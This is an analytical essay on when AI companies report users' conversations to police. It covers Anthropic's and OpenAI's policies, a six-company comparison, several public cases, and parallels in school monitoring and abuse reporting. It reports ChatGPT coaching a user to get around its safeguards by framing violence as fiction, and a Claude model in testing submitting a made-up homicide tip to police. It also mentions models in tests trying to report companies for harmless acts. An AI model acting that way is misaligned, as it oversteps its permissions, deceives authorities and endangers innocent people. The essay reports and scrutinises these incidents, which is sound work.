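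This near-ban is unusual, because Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgement instead of giving it fixed rules. Askell and colleagues make exceptions where mistakes would do so much harm that predictability matters, where judgement may not be reliable enough, and where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. All of these apply to reporting a user. For example, an abusive man could open his former partner's laptop and type threats in her name, hoping that the model would send the police to her door, but this can't work if the model never contacts the police.

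One drawback of the rule is that some businesses may run a model without anyone reviewing its conversations, so no one but the user might know about the gun and Friday. Anthropic concedes that the rule can require Claude to do less than an exemplary professional would, but presents the restriction as temporary. The tests in which models tried to report companies for harmless acts are a good reason to keep it for now.

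### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It organised the new version around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

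According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend. At stage B, this guidance supports interpreting the man's question in light of his earlier rage. One foreseeable consequence of answering is that he will be waiting when she leaves work.

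OpenAI's earlier rules were more specific about bad intentions. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), the model should refuse to help a user who has indicated that they intend to do something illicit, even with a task it would otherwise help with, but it can still discuss the subject in general terms. In an example from the first version of the Spec (2024), the model should tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for, but should not tell someone how to get away with shoplifting.

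The 2025 version also limits what the model may do against a user. If someone seems to be in imminent danger, the model should try to prevent the harm by talking to the user, even if the user doesn't want to discuss it. It should not intervene outside the conversation, because it knows too little about the user's situation. Another rule forbids the model to adopt its own goals, including enforcing law or morality through whistleblowing or vigilantism.

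Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so these limits have probably survived in substance. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. Stage B is difficult because the man has revealed a motive for harming her but not an intention to do it. A worked example of that kind would be more useful than another in which the user announces a crime.

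OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a further reason for keeping its models from acting as moral enforcers. It argues that if the company trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. The objection is stronger when a model reports people, because police could then come to someone's home on the basis of the company's moral views.

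Neither document reliably describes how the models behave. The web version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* still warned in late November 2026 that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec and is looking for new ways to train them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### OpenAI's "imminent and credible" test

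The law leaves many decisions about refusing and reporting to the companies. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) say the relationship between AI developers and users is governed by a patchwork of trade agreements, national rules, voluntary principles and each developer's terms of use. OpenAI has published more than its competitors about when it will report a user, and has changed its test at least once.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. According to O’Leary, the company had not referred the Tumbler Ridge attacker two months earlier because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account. The looser criteria in her letter of 26 February 2026 allow a referral when there might be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and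 timing.

OpenAI repeated the change in a public notice that April. In the notice, it also replaced "may refer" with a plain statement that it notifies the police when a case meets its test.

The most important change is that reviewers look for a risk, which is their own estimate of what the user might do, rather than a plan he has revealed. Cheon and colleagues warn that this looser test could lead OpenAI to refer people based on predictions about them. The wording of OpenAI's notice adds to this danger because it covers a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence". Almost any angry message creates a potential risk, so the limit on referrals depends on how reviewers apply the words "imminent" and "credible". It's hard to see how they can call violence imminent when the user has given no hint of a date, unless other facts show that he is nearly ready.

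The change matters more at stage B than at stage C. At stage B, the man has mentioned only the woman. The old test would almost certainly have ruled out a referral, but the new one might allow it if a reviewer found the man's rage alarming enough, even though the evidence is still too weak to justify one. By stage C, he has also mentioned a gun and a day, so a reviewer who believed the worst interpretation could have referred him under the old test.

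O'Leary's letter also addressed banned users who return. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts, but it missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account until the police released the attacker's name. The company promised to improve that system, periodically review the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence, and establish direct contacts with the Canadian police. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists a further commitment to re-examine past cases under the new criteria. This is worth doing whenever a company loosens its criteria, because a user it banned under the old ones may still be dangerous.

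Later documents have not made the test much clearer. OpenAI updated its US privacy policy in September 2026 but did not include the flexible criteria. OpenAI also reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter, which is a start on the transparency O'Leary promised but doesn't show which facts persuaded the reviewers. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis, whom Cheon and colleagues cite, wrote earlier in 2026 that companies' criteria, referral volumes and error rates were largely undisclosed.

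### Comparing six companies

The most careful comparison of these policies is an October 2026 study by Cheon and colleagues. They assessed 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, including privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices, against eight criteria for a justified referral. To justify a referral, a company must meet the "required" criteria. It must also meet the "presumptive" criteria, unless a narrow exception that it published in advance applies. The "recommended" criteria give users more protection, but a referral can be justified without them.

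| Criterion | Strength | What the companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Imminence | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to imminent risks |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| Judgement based on facts, human review and published deciding factors | Required | Only OpenAI commits to human review; no company publishes the deciding factors |
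| Suitable recipient, with self-harm cases kept from the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI keeps self-harm cases from the police |
| Only necessary information passed on, with its types disclosed | Required | Microsoft names the types and promises "limited information" |
| Separate control over using the chat to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| Advance notice of the criteria and procedure | Required | Only OpenAI describes both |
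| Notice to the user once the danger has passed | Recommended | No company promises it |

(The last two rows are parts of a single criterion.)

No company discloses which facts decide whether it reports a user. OpenAI names the people who review a case and the material they look at, but a user can't tell whether mentioning a gun would be enough to be reported. The other companies disclose less. Anthropic reserves the right to report users at its "sole discretion", and its privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property as well as people. Microsoft may report crimes against itself, its staff or its customers. Google and xAI refer only to sharing or disclosing information and don't name the police as a recipient.

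The three evaluators, who also wrote the study, worked separately and made 48 judgements each, eight for every company. They all agreed on 41 of the 48, or 85 per cent, and the majority decided the other seven. Six of the 41 were easy to agree on because they concerned notice after a referral, which no company mentioned. Without those six, the rate is 83 per cent. Cheon and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement shows only that the evaluators applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines were right.

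OpenAI's good result depends on the guideline that the more specific document prevails. Its safety notice limits referrals to imminent violence, but its privacy policy also allows it to share information with governments to protect property or deal with violations of its terms. The evaluators first treated the privacy policy as the company's real limit, then adopted the guideline and judged the seven affected items again. Without it, they would not have judged any company to limit referrals to imminent danger or to threats to life and physical safety.

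The researchers would have done better to settle the rule before anyone judged the documents, but they report both sets of results. The findings about deciding factors, identifiable targets and later notice are the same in both sets. The companies also caused the ambiguity themselves, and OpenAI could remove it with a sentence stating which document governs referrals.

A study of documents can't establish what companies do. Anthropic's policies don't promise that a person will review a case before it goes to the police, but according to Cheon and colleagues, its staff did review the messages of the Florida woman who called Claude her diary, so its practice in that case was better than its documents. A company could also publish a narrow test and ignore it. A company can also change its practice before it updates its documents. OpenAI described its looser criteria to the Canadian government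 two months before it published them in a notice. Finding out how companies apply their rules would require access to their case files.

### The case for publishing the threshold

If a company publishes the criteria it uses to decide when to report users, they can predict whether it will report what they write. A crime novelist could learn that a violent scene alone won't lead to a report, and a man whose partner has just left him could learn the same about expressing rage. He might then say more to a model that could calm him down.

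Publication would also give users a standard to cite when they complain. A user who was only joking could point out that his messages mentioned no weapon, date or preparations. But he can complain only if he knows about the referral, and none of the six companies promises to tell him. Cheon and colleagues recommend telling users once the danger is over, unless this would obstruct an investigation or put someone at risk. Several of the companies already follow a similar principle for government requests. Google, for example, may withhold notice in an emergency but notifies the user if it learns that the emergency has passed.

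An auditor needs written criteria too, so that she can read a random sample of referrals and count how many met the company's own test. She should also read cases that reviewers dismissed. Otherwise she would find needless referrals but miss dangerous people whom the company did not refer.

Publishing the factors that decide whether a user is reported would probably help attackers less than it seems. OpenAI has already revealed that target, means and timing matter, and has warned that leaving them out won't necessarily prevent a referral. A man planning to shoot a woman will also get little useful help with his plan if he conceals the gun, the date and her name. Still, the usual argument for secrecy is that attackers would use the criteria to avoid a report, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account shows that banned users can get around a safeguard. An attacker could spread the details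 over several accounts, and knowing exactly which combination triggers a review would help him.

Cheon and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish the deciding factors and the exceptions, but not the detection algorithm. Similarly, the law on tax evasion is public, but the American tax agency doesn't reveal the formula it uses to select returns for an audit.

A better objection is that a published test could make reviewers too rigid. If the test mentions a weapon and a date, a reviewer might dismiss a frightening case that has neither, because he expects a complaint if he departs from the rule. Victims' lawyers would also cite every departure in court. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing worked examples alongside the factors. Cheon and colleagues offer four:

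- A user pours out his anger and writes that he wants to kill people, but mentions no means, date or preparations. The company doesn't refer him, though the model can suggest counselling.
- A user writes that he will hurt a particular person tonight with a knife he has. If a reviewer finds the threat credible in context, the company refers him and passes on only the threat and the details needed to identify him.
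- A user has bought a gun for an attack but has set no date or place. The company may refer him under the published exception if a reviewer confirms that he intends to attack and realistically could.
- A user writes that he will hurt his family and then kill himself. The company assesses the danger to the family for a referral and directs him to crisis support for the danger to himself.

The man at stage A is in the same position as the first user. At stage C he falls between the second and the third, since he has given a date but hasn't said he bought the gun to hurt anyone. A reviewer would have to infer that purpose from his earlier messages. Applying the examples would still take judgement, but they would show him and everyone else roughly where the company draws the line.

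Companies could also give their full criteria to a regulator and publish a summary, as Canada's Bill C-34 would partly require. The regulator could then check details that would help an attacker if published. CIGI prefers voluntary standards that governments develop with companies, the police and health professionals. It objects that a strict legal duty would make technology companies responsible for predicting violent crime, which they are poorly equipped to do. This is a reasonable argument against punishing a company for every attack it misses. But companies that review threats already make such predictions, and they would still make them under voluntary standards. Publishing the criteria would at least let outsiders see how they make them.

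### Why a person should decide on a referral

Cheon and colleagues treat human review as essential because it checks software that can be wrong and makes someone responsible for a decision that could lead to an arrest. In the invented example of 100 million users, reviewers reduced about 100,000 false flags to 1,000. A model that reported everyone the detector flagged would send all 100,000 false flags to the police.

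Models also tend to repeat their mistakes. Every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so a model that mistakes one style of horror fiction for planning may do so in thousands of conversations on the same day. A human reviewer can make the same mistake, but it affects only the cases he handles, and a colleague may notice. He can also look at the account's history, ask a specialist, and call the police back if he learns he was wrong.

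Human review requires a stranger to read private messages, and it takes time that the woman may not have if Friday is tomorrow. Reviewers can also make poor decisions. A person reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in 2025, and OpenAI now says it would refer that account. Reviewers also can't catch conversations that the software doesn't send them.

Models may eventually judge these cases more accurately than people do, which would be a reason to give them a larger role, but the problem of responsibility would remain. If the police arrest the wrong man, a court can question the employee who reported him and the company can discipline her, but neither can do anything comparable with a model.

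A provider can use a model's judgement without letting it contact the police. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to use an authorised reporting channel, so the company could give the model a way to send a worrying conversation to trained staff with a short explanation. Because the model reads the whole conversation, it might detect that a question about a woman's working hours followed two weeks of angry messages, which a simple keyword filter would miss. The company should tell users that the channel exists and test it on large numbers of angry but harmless conversations, because sending all of those to reviewers could delay their response to a real threat.

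## Cases in which a conversation was, or was not, reported

Outsiders can judge how companies apply these rules only from the few public cases. In Canada, OpenAI banned a user without telling the police, and she later killed eight people. In San Francisco and Florida, Anthropic reported users who had written about shooting people and may not have meant it. In Philadelphia, a model Anthropic was testing sent the police a tip it had made up.

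### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Some of her posts contained scenarios of gun violence, according to insauga's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, add that the software flagged her conversations several times that month.

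Reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated the posts and that some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian authorities. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it had found no "credible and imminent planning".

On 10 February 2026, about eight months later, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then killed five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school and shot herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as a police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI also found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

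The eight-month gap matters because the reviewers were looking for an imminent plan, and there may not have been one in June 2025. If there wasn't, they applied their test correctly, but it was poorly suited to a user who would become dangerous later. OpenAI might have had another chance to report her. O'Leary wrote two weeks after the killings that the company had begun refining its referral criteria "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. If the looser criteria were in use before the attack, a review of old bans might have led OpenAI to refer her in time.

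O'Leary's letter called the killings an unspeakable tragedy but did not apologise. That spring, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. It is unclear whether a call would have prevented the attack, because the police already knew a good deal about her. The RCMP said that officers had visited the family's home several times over concerns about her mental health and had detained her for psychiatric assessment more than once. About two years before the attack, they had seized guns from the home, then returned them after the lawful owner asked for them.

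A sceptic could argue that one more report would have made little difference. Officers might have talked to her and left, as the campus police did with Prosenjit Poddar. Even if they had detained her in June, she would probably have been free long before February. Taking the returned guns away again might not have stopped her either, because the RCMP said they had never seized the main gun used at the school. And if the American prosecutors are right, she had a human accomplice who gave her advice and money.

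But the police could have combined the posts with a history that OpenAI couldn't see. Suppose the posts alone implied a 1 per cent chance of a killing, and her record multiplied the odds by ten. The police would then have put the risk at about 9 per cent, which was enough to justify a referral in the earlier invented example. To let the police make that connection, OpenAI would have had to refer every user whose posts implied a 1 per cent risk, and most of them would have had no such record. OpenAI could more easily justify those referrals if officers searched their own files first and stopped when they found nothing.

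In September 2026, the American magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. ChatGPT told her, "Just be clever about it," according to the magazine's reporter, Follman, in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026).

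The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) reports that Follman was still trying to get answers from OpenAI that week. If his account is accurate, OpenAI's failure began with the model's answers, before the decision about the police. A company has more reason to act when its product has coached a user in this way than when it has only read her fantasies.

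Which account she used also matters. If she had these conversations before the ban, reviewers could have read them in June 2025, and their finding of no credible planning is harder to defend. If she had them on the second account, the main failure was that OpenAI didn't notice she had come back.

### San Francisco

In August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police. The details come from police records that The San Francisco Standard reviewed, as summarised in Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026).

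The company told the police that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. But the employee who spoke to officers said he wasn't worried for his own safety and wanted the incident documented. Nobody arrested or charged the man, who told the Standard that he had been joking and was embarrassed.

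Anthropic named him but refused to show the police his messages, citing an internal policy, as Boguslaw reports in *The American Prospect*. Such a policy has the merit of keeping the rest of a user's conversations private unless the police get a warrant, but officers can't judge from a company's summary whether a man was joking. If the summary was based only on the remark about Amodei, it made the threat sound much worse than it was. Anthropic could have quoted the threatening lines and withheld everything else.

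The records include at least nine reports that Anthropic made in 2026 about threats to its staff or offices. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or the company's support service, and in each of those cases Anthropic gave the police details that identified the user.

One of these users wrote on 29 July that they would bomb the company's headquarters that afternoon, and told Claude to call 911. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and an emergency number. Anthropic reported the threat the next day, and its analyst told the police that he didn't find it credible, since no attack had occurred. The report came too late to stop the attack the user had described, though it might still have helped if the user had tried again. A company that limits referrals to imminent danger needs reviewers who can act within hours.

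Anthropic had better evidence in June, when an Oklahoma man who couldn't get a refund wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check, found a history of violence, and judged the threat credible, although he noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later told the Standard that the company "did what it was supposed to do" and that he still had his account.

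Anthropic reported threats against itself in all these cases. Anyone who receives a threat may tell the police, so the company needs less justification here than when it reports what a user says about a stranger. But it also has more reason to overreact. Common Dreams, citing the Standard, quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor who expects AI companies to face more pressure to report harmless people as the companies become more hated. He has some sympathy for the companies because they could face significant liability if they stayed silent and a crime followed.

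Boguslaw objects to a wider system in which Anthropic's security staff track "persons of interest" over time and monitor protests near its executives. Tracking someone who has made repeated threats is an ordinary part of threat assessment. But protesting against AI is lawful, and if reviewers treated it as a sign of danger, they would be more likely to report a critic of the company than another user who made the same bad joke.

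### Florida

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote to Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office right then. About 20 hours later, she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. Anthropic's software flagged the messages and its reviewers alerted law enforcement, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026), which draws on coverage of the arrest report.

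Deputies arrested her at home before the end of the month, no more than four days after her second message. She faces a felony charge of making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she told officers she used Claude like a diary. Anthropic had not confirmed its part in the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared on 5 October, so the public account of its decision came from the authorities.

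She named a target, a weapon and a time in her messages, the kind of detail OpenAI used to look for before referring a user. The time in her first message had passed without an attack, and a reviewer could reasonably have read that message as an outburst. Her second message was more worrying because she mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's decision to ask someone to check on her was defensible on those facts.

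The arrest and the charge need stronger evidence than the referral did. Whether she had bought a gun would be better evidence of her intent than anything she said after her arrest.

The sheriff's deputies were also dealing with a threat against themselves. They had good reason to take it seriously, but people who believe that someone wants to shoot them are not well placed to judge calmly whether that person is venting. A provider that reports a threat against a police force could also send the report to a neighbouring force or a state agency.

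Dellinger links the referral to a support page where Anthropic says it may disclose information in an emergency that could lead to imminent physical harm or death. That passage is an exception to the company's rule on answering government requests. A user who read it might not realise that Anthropic can also contact the police without being asked.

### Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Nobody had confided in the model, and it was not predicting a crime, but the case shows what can go wrong when a model is able to contact the police by itself.

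Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One of the pages had a police form for tips about a homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but it had not told the model to avoid forms.

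An Anthropic AI model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, but a filter discarded it as spam before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in telling them "unacceptable".

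Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October, 83 days after the tip. It does not name the police force. It groups the incident with others in which Claude exploited a software flaw or worked around restrictions, and describes the real-world impact of all of them as minimal. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

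"Minimal" is a fair description of the harm, but largely because a spam filter blocked the tip. If a detective had read it, he might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or begun to suspect someone who lived on that street. The police can question a person who sends a false tip and perhaps prosecute him. Anthropic took weeks to notice this tip, and a model can send thousands before anyone notices.

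The model also differs from the ones that emailed regulators in tests such as SnitchBench. Those models were responding to evidence of wrongdoing, whereas this one seems to have filled in a form because people often do that on web pages. Training a model not to act as a whistleblower might therefore not prevent this kind of mistake. Letting the model submit forms only on approved sites would be more reliable, because a list of forbidden actions will always leave something out.

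### What a few cases can prove

People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. In a 1996 experiment, Susan and Gary LaBine gave people accounts of a therapist treating a possibly dangerous patient. People who read that the patient had become violent were more likely to find the therapist negligent than people who read that he hadn't, although the therapist acted the same way in both accounts. Anyone who reads the Tumbler Ridge posts now will have the same difficulty judging what was foreseeable. OpenAI said after the killings that it would refer the account today, so that statement is also weaker evidence of better judgement than it seems.

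Whether OpenAI should have reported her based on what it knew in June 2025 depends partly on how many other accounts looked just as alarming. If there were ten such accounts, including hers, and one user went on to kill, the risk for each was 10 per cent, and a referral would meet the threshold in the invented example. If there were 1,000, the risk for each was 0.1 per cent, and a referral would fall far short. The killings don't show how many such accounts there were.

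Public knowledge of these cases is also very uneven. Tumbler Ridge became known because people died, the Florida case because of an arrest, and the San Francisco case because journalists read police records. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a blog post of 1 December, counted two referrals by Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) had already linked to an October article whose headline gave the number as at least three. The San Francisco records, which cover a single police force, contain five referrals that began in chats or support messages. Almost none of the 200-odd referrals OpenAI made in one quarter have become public.

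Mistaken referrals are especially easy to miss. If an officer looks up a user, finds nothing and closes the file, the user may never learn that anyone reported him. The mistakes that become public will usually be those that led to an arrest, so people who judge by them will overestimate the harm a typical mistake does and underestimate how many there are.

Successful referrals are just as hard to identify. The case of the Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend is perhaps the best public candidate for a referral that prevented an attack, but his guilty plea for stalking doesn't establish that he would have killed her. The referral of the Brazilian farmer may have harmed an innocent man or stopped a dangerous one.

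A single case can still disprove a general claim. Tumbler Ridge shows that a company won't always call the police when some of its reviewers are alarmed, and San Francisco shows that a company can report a user without its own staff believing the threat. But a policy on when to report depends mainly on how often these things happen, which neither case shows.

Companies could learn more about the effect of referrals by comparing users who just qualified for one with users who fell just short. OpenAI's staff already rate risk against structured criteria. If the ratings are fine-grained enough, users just above and just below the threshold should be much alike apart from the referral, so a difference in later violence would suggest what effect the referral had.

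This would not work for killings, because they are too rare. If 1 per cent of the users just below the line killed someone and a referral halved the risk, a study of 1,000 users on each side would find about ten killings among those not referred and five among those referred, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would have to count assaults as well, and they couldn't rely on arrests alone, because the police may watch referred users more closely. At about 200 referrals a quarter, OpenAI would need more than a year to make 1,000, and far longer to make 1,000 close to the line, so several companies would probably have to pool their records.

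## What school monitoring, platform reporting and gun-removal orders have produced

AI companies began referring users to the police only recently, and they publish little about what happens afterwards. American schools, internet platforms, banks and courts have acted on warning signs for longer, some of them for decades. Their records give some evidence of how often such systems hurt innocent people and whether they prevent harm, although most of these institutions count reports far more carefully than they measure results.

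### Software that reads pupils' messages

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. The software looks for signs that a child may hurt themselves or someone else, then notifies school staff and sometimes the police. This resembles what an AI provider does, because the software screens private writing by people who mostly mean no harm.

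The companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so the Associated Press requested records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Lurye's *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025), the resulting investigation, reports that Gaggle notified the district of more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. In one case, Gaggle flagged a photography class's pictures as containing nudity and deleted them from the pupils' online storage, but pupils who had kept copies could show that the software was wrong.

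If a third of alerts concerned real problems, the software was much more accurate than the hypothetical detector for 100 million users, which was right in one flag out of a thousand. But those problems did not necessarily involve planned violence. The software can also flag a large share of pupils. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10 per cent of the district's enrolment, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school it flagged about one in four. One girl there had to see the principal because she wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene.

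A counsellor in the same district said that alerts let her meet pupils she didn't know. That is a fair defence of false alarms when the worst consequence is a conversation with a counsellor, but not when the police come.

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle, a school monitoring service, flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

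Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the AP that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A company that sells monitoring software in a state with such a law can predict that schools will report some of the children it flags to the police.

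Lightspeed says its software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". But a pupil in Florida told the AP that two students at her school typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer, deleted it, and were taken away within about five minutes. Criminal law gives people room to change their minds about a plan, and these students may have done so before anyone arrived.

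Lurye also describes a case in which a platform made the referral. A teenage girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been close to suicide, and an examination may have saved them. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told the AP that many children remember such examinations as traumatic. The district has published nothing showing how many of the 72 examinations were needed.

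School officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But nobody knows how many of those pupils would have died or hurt someone without the software, or how many a friend or teacher would have helped anyway. Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, reviewed such software in 2023 and found little evidence of either benefits or harms. Researchers could learn more by comparing districts that adopted it in different years, but they would need many districts because suicides and attacks are rare in any one.

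Collecting alarming messages in one place also creates a risk that they will be exposed. When reporters from the AP and The Seattle Times asked the Vancouver district for records, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents that were not password-protected, according to The Independent. An AI provider's review queue would contain similar material about adults.

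### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Under US federal law (18 U.S.C. 2258A), a company that becomes aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, runs the tipline and passes reports to the police. Since 2024 companies have also had to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone communicates with a child to commit a sexual offence.

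NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, about 99 per cent of them from companies. NCMEC identified more than 53,000, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. More than 10 per cent of the companies' reports contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. Among companies that made at least 100 reports, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, omitted this information more than half the time. NCMEC says xAI's reports improved early in 2026.

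Online enticement is the category most like a planned attack, because a company often has to judge from a conversation what an adult means to do. Reports of it rose by 158 per cent in 2025, to 1.4 million, partly because of the new duty to report it. More than 800 of them concerned an offender who had travelled to meet a child. The increase shows how quickly the number of reports can grow once companies have to make them, but it isn't evidence that the duty is a mistake, because much of it may reflect abuse that companies had previously ignored.

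Police officers struggle to identify the urgent cases among reports of online child exploitation. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 66 people from technology companies, law enforcement and civil society. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary of the study, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, an officer might receive two reports that each describe a person uploading one illegal image. The officer cannot tell from the reports that investigating one would lead nowhere, while investigating the other would uncover a man who is abusing a child.

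The researchers blame careless reports, NCMEC's difficulty in keeping technical staff, and the law. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC is a government body or agent, so if it told companies what to look for, courts might treat their searches as government searches. Another appeals court held in 2021 that the police need a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the company has viewed. Companies often report such files automatically. Some contain illegal images that people have shared widely out of outrage or as a sick joke, and officers spend a lot of time closing those cases.

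Grossman and colleagues still regard the tipline as enormously valuable, because it leads to children being rescued and abusers being prosecuted. They recommend better reports and more money for NCMEC. If an AI provider's staff read a conversation before the company refers it, the police may avoid some of the delay that unread files cause.

### Known images, new images and plans

Companies find many illegal images by comparing hashes, short codes that software calculates from files to identify them. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to a list that 78 companies use. When a user uploads a file, the software only has to determine whether it matches one that people have already judged illegal. Mistakes are possible, but anyone authorised to view the file can check.

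A new photograph is harder to screen because the software has to classify what the image shows. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen penis for a video consultation with a doctor. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. Two days after the father took the pictures, Google disabled his account for "harmful content", according to Gizmodo. It also reported him to the CyberTipline and rejected his appeal. About ten months later, he learned that the police had investigated him and obtained search warrants for his Google data.

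Police cleared both him and a Houston father whom Google had reported over similar pictures. The digital rights group EFF says that Google employees had looked through all of the San Francisco father's family photographs, and that the company refused to restore his account even when he sent it the police's findings. The Independent reported that he lost his phone plan and more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, including pictures of his son's first years.

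A Google spokesperson said the company follows American law in defining child sexual abuse material, according to PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid*. This doesn't explain why Google kept punishing the man after the police, who had far better evidence than it did, closed their case.

Many other people may have lost accounts in this way. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about suspended Instagram and Facebook accounts, and many said that Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation (BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* tells some of their stories). These people chose to complain, so their number is weak evidence of Meta's error rate. Human review can also miss mistakes. A moderator rechecked one user's case and upheld the ban, but Instagram later restored the account and admitted that he had done nothing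 wrong, according to Slashdot.

An AI provider trying to detect a planned killing has a harder task than Google had. A doctor or police officer could tell what the father's photographs showed by looking at them, but nobody can establish what the man in the example will do on Friday by reading his messages more carefully.

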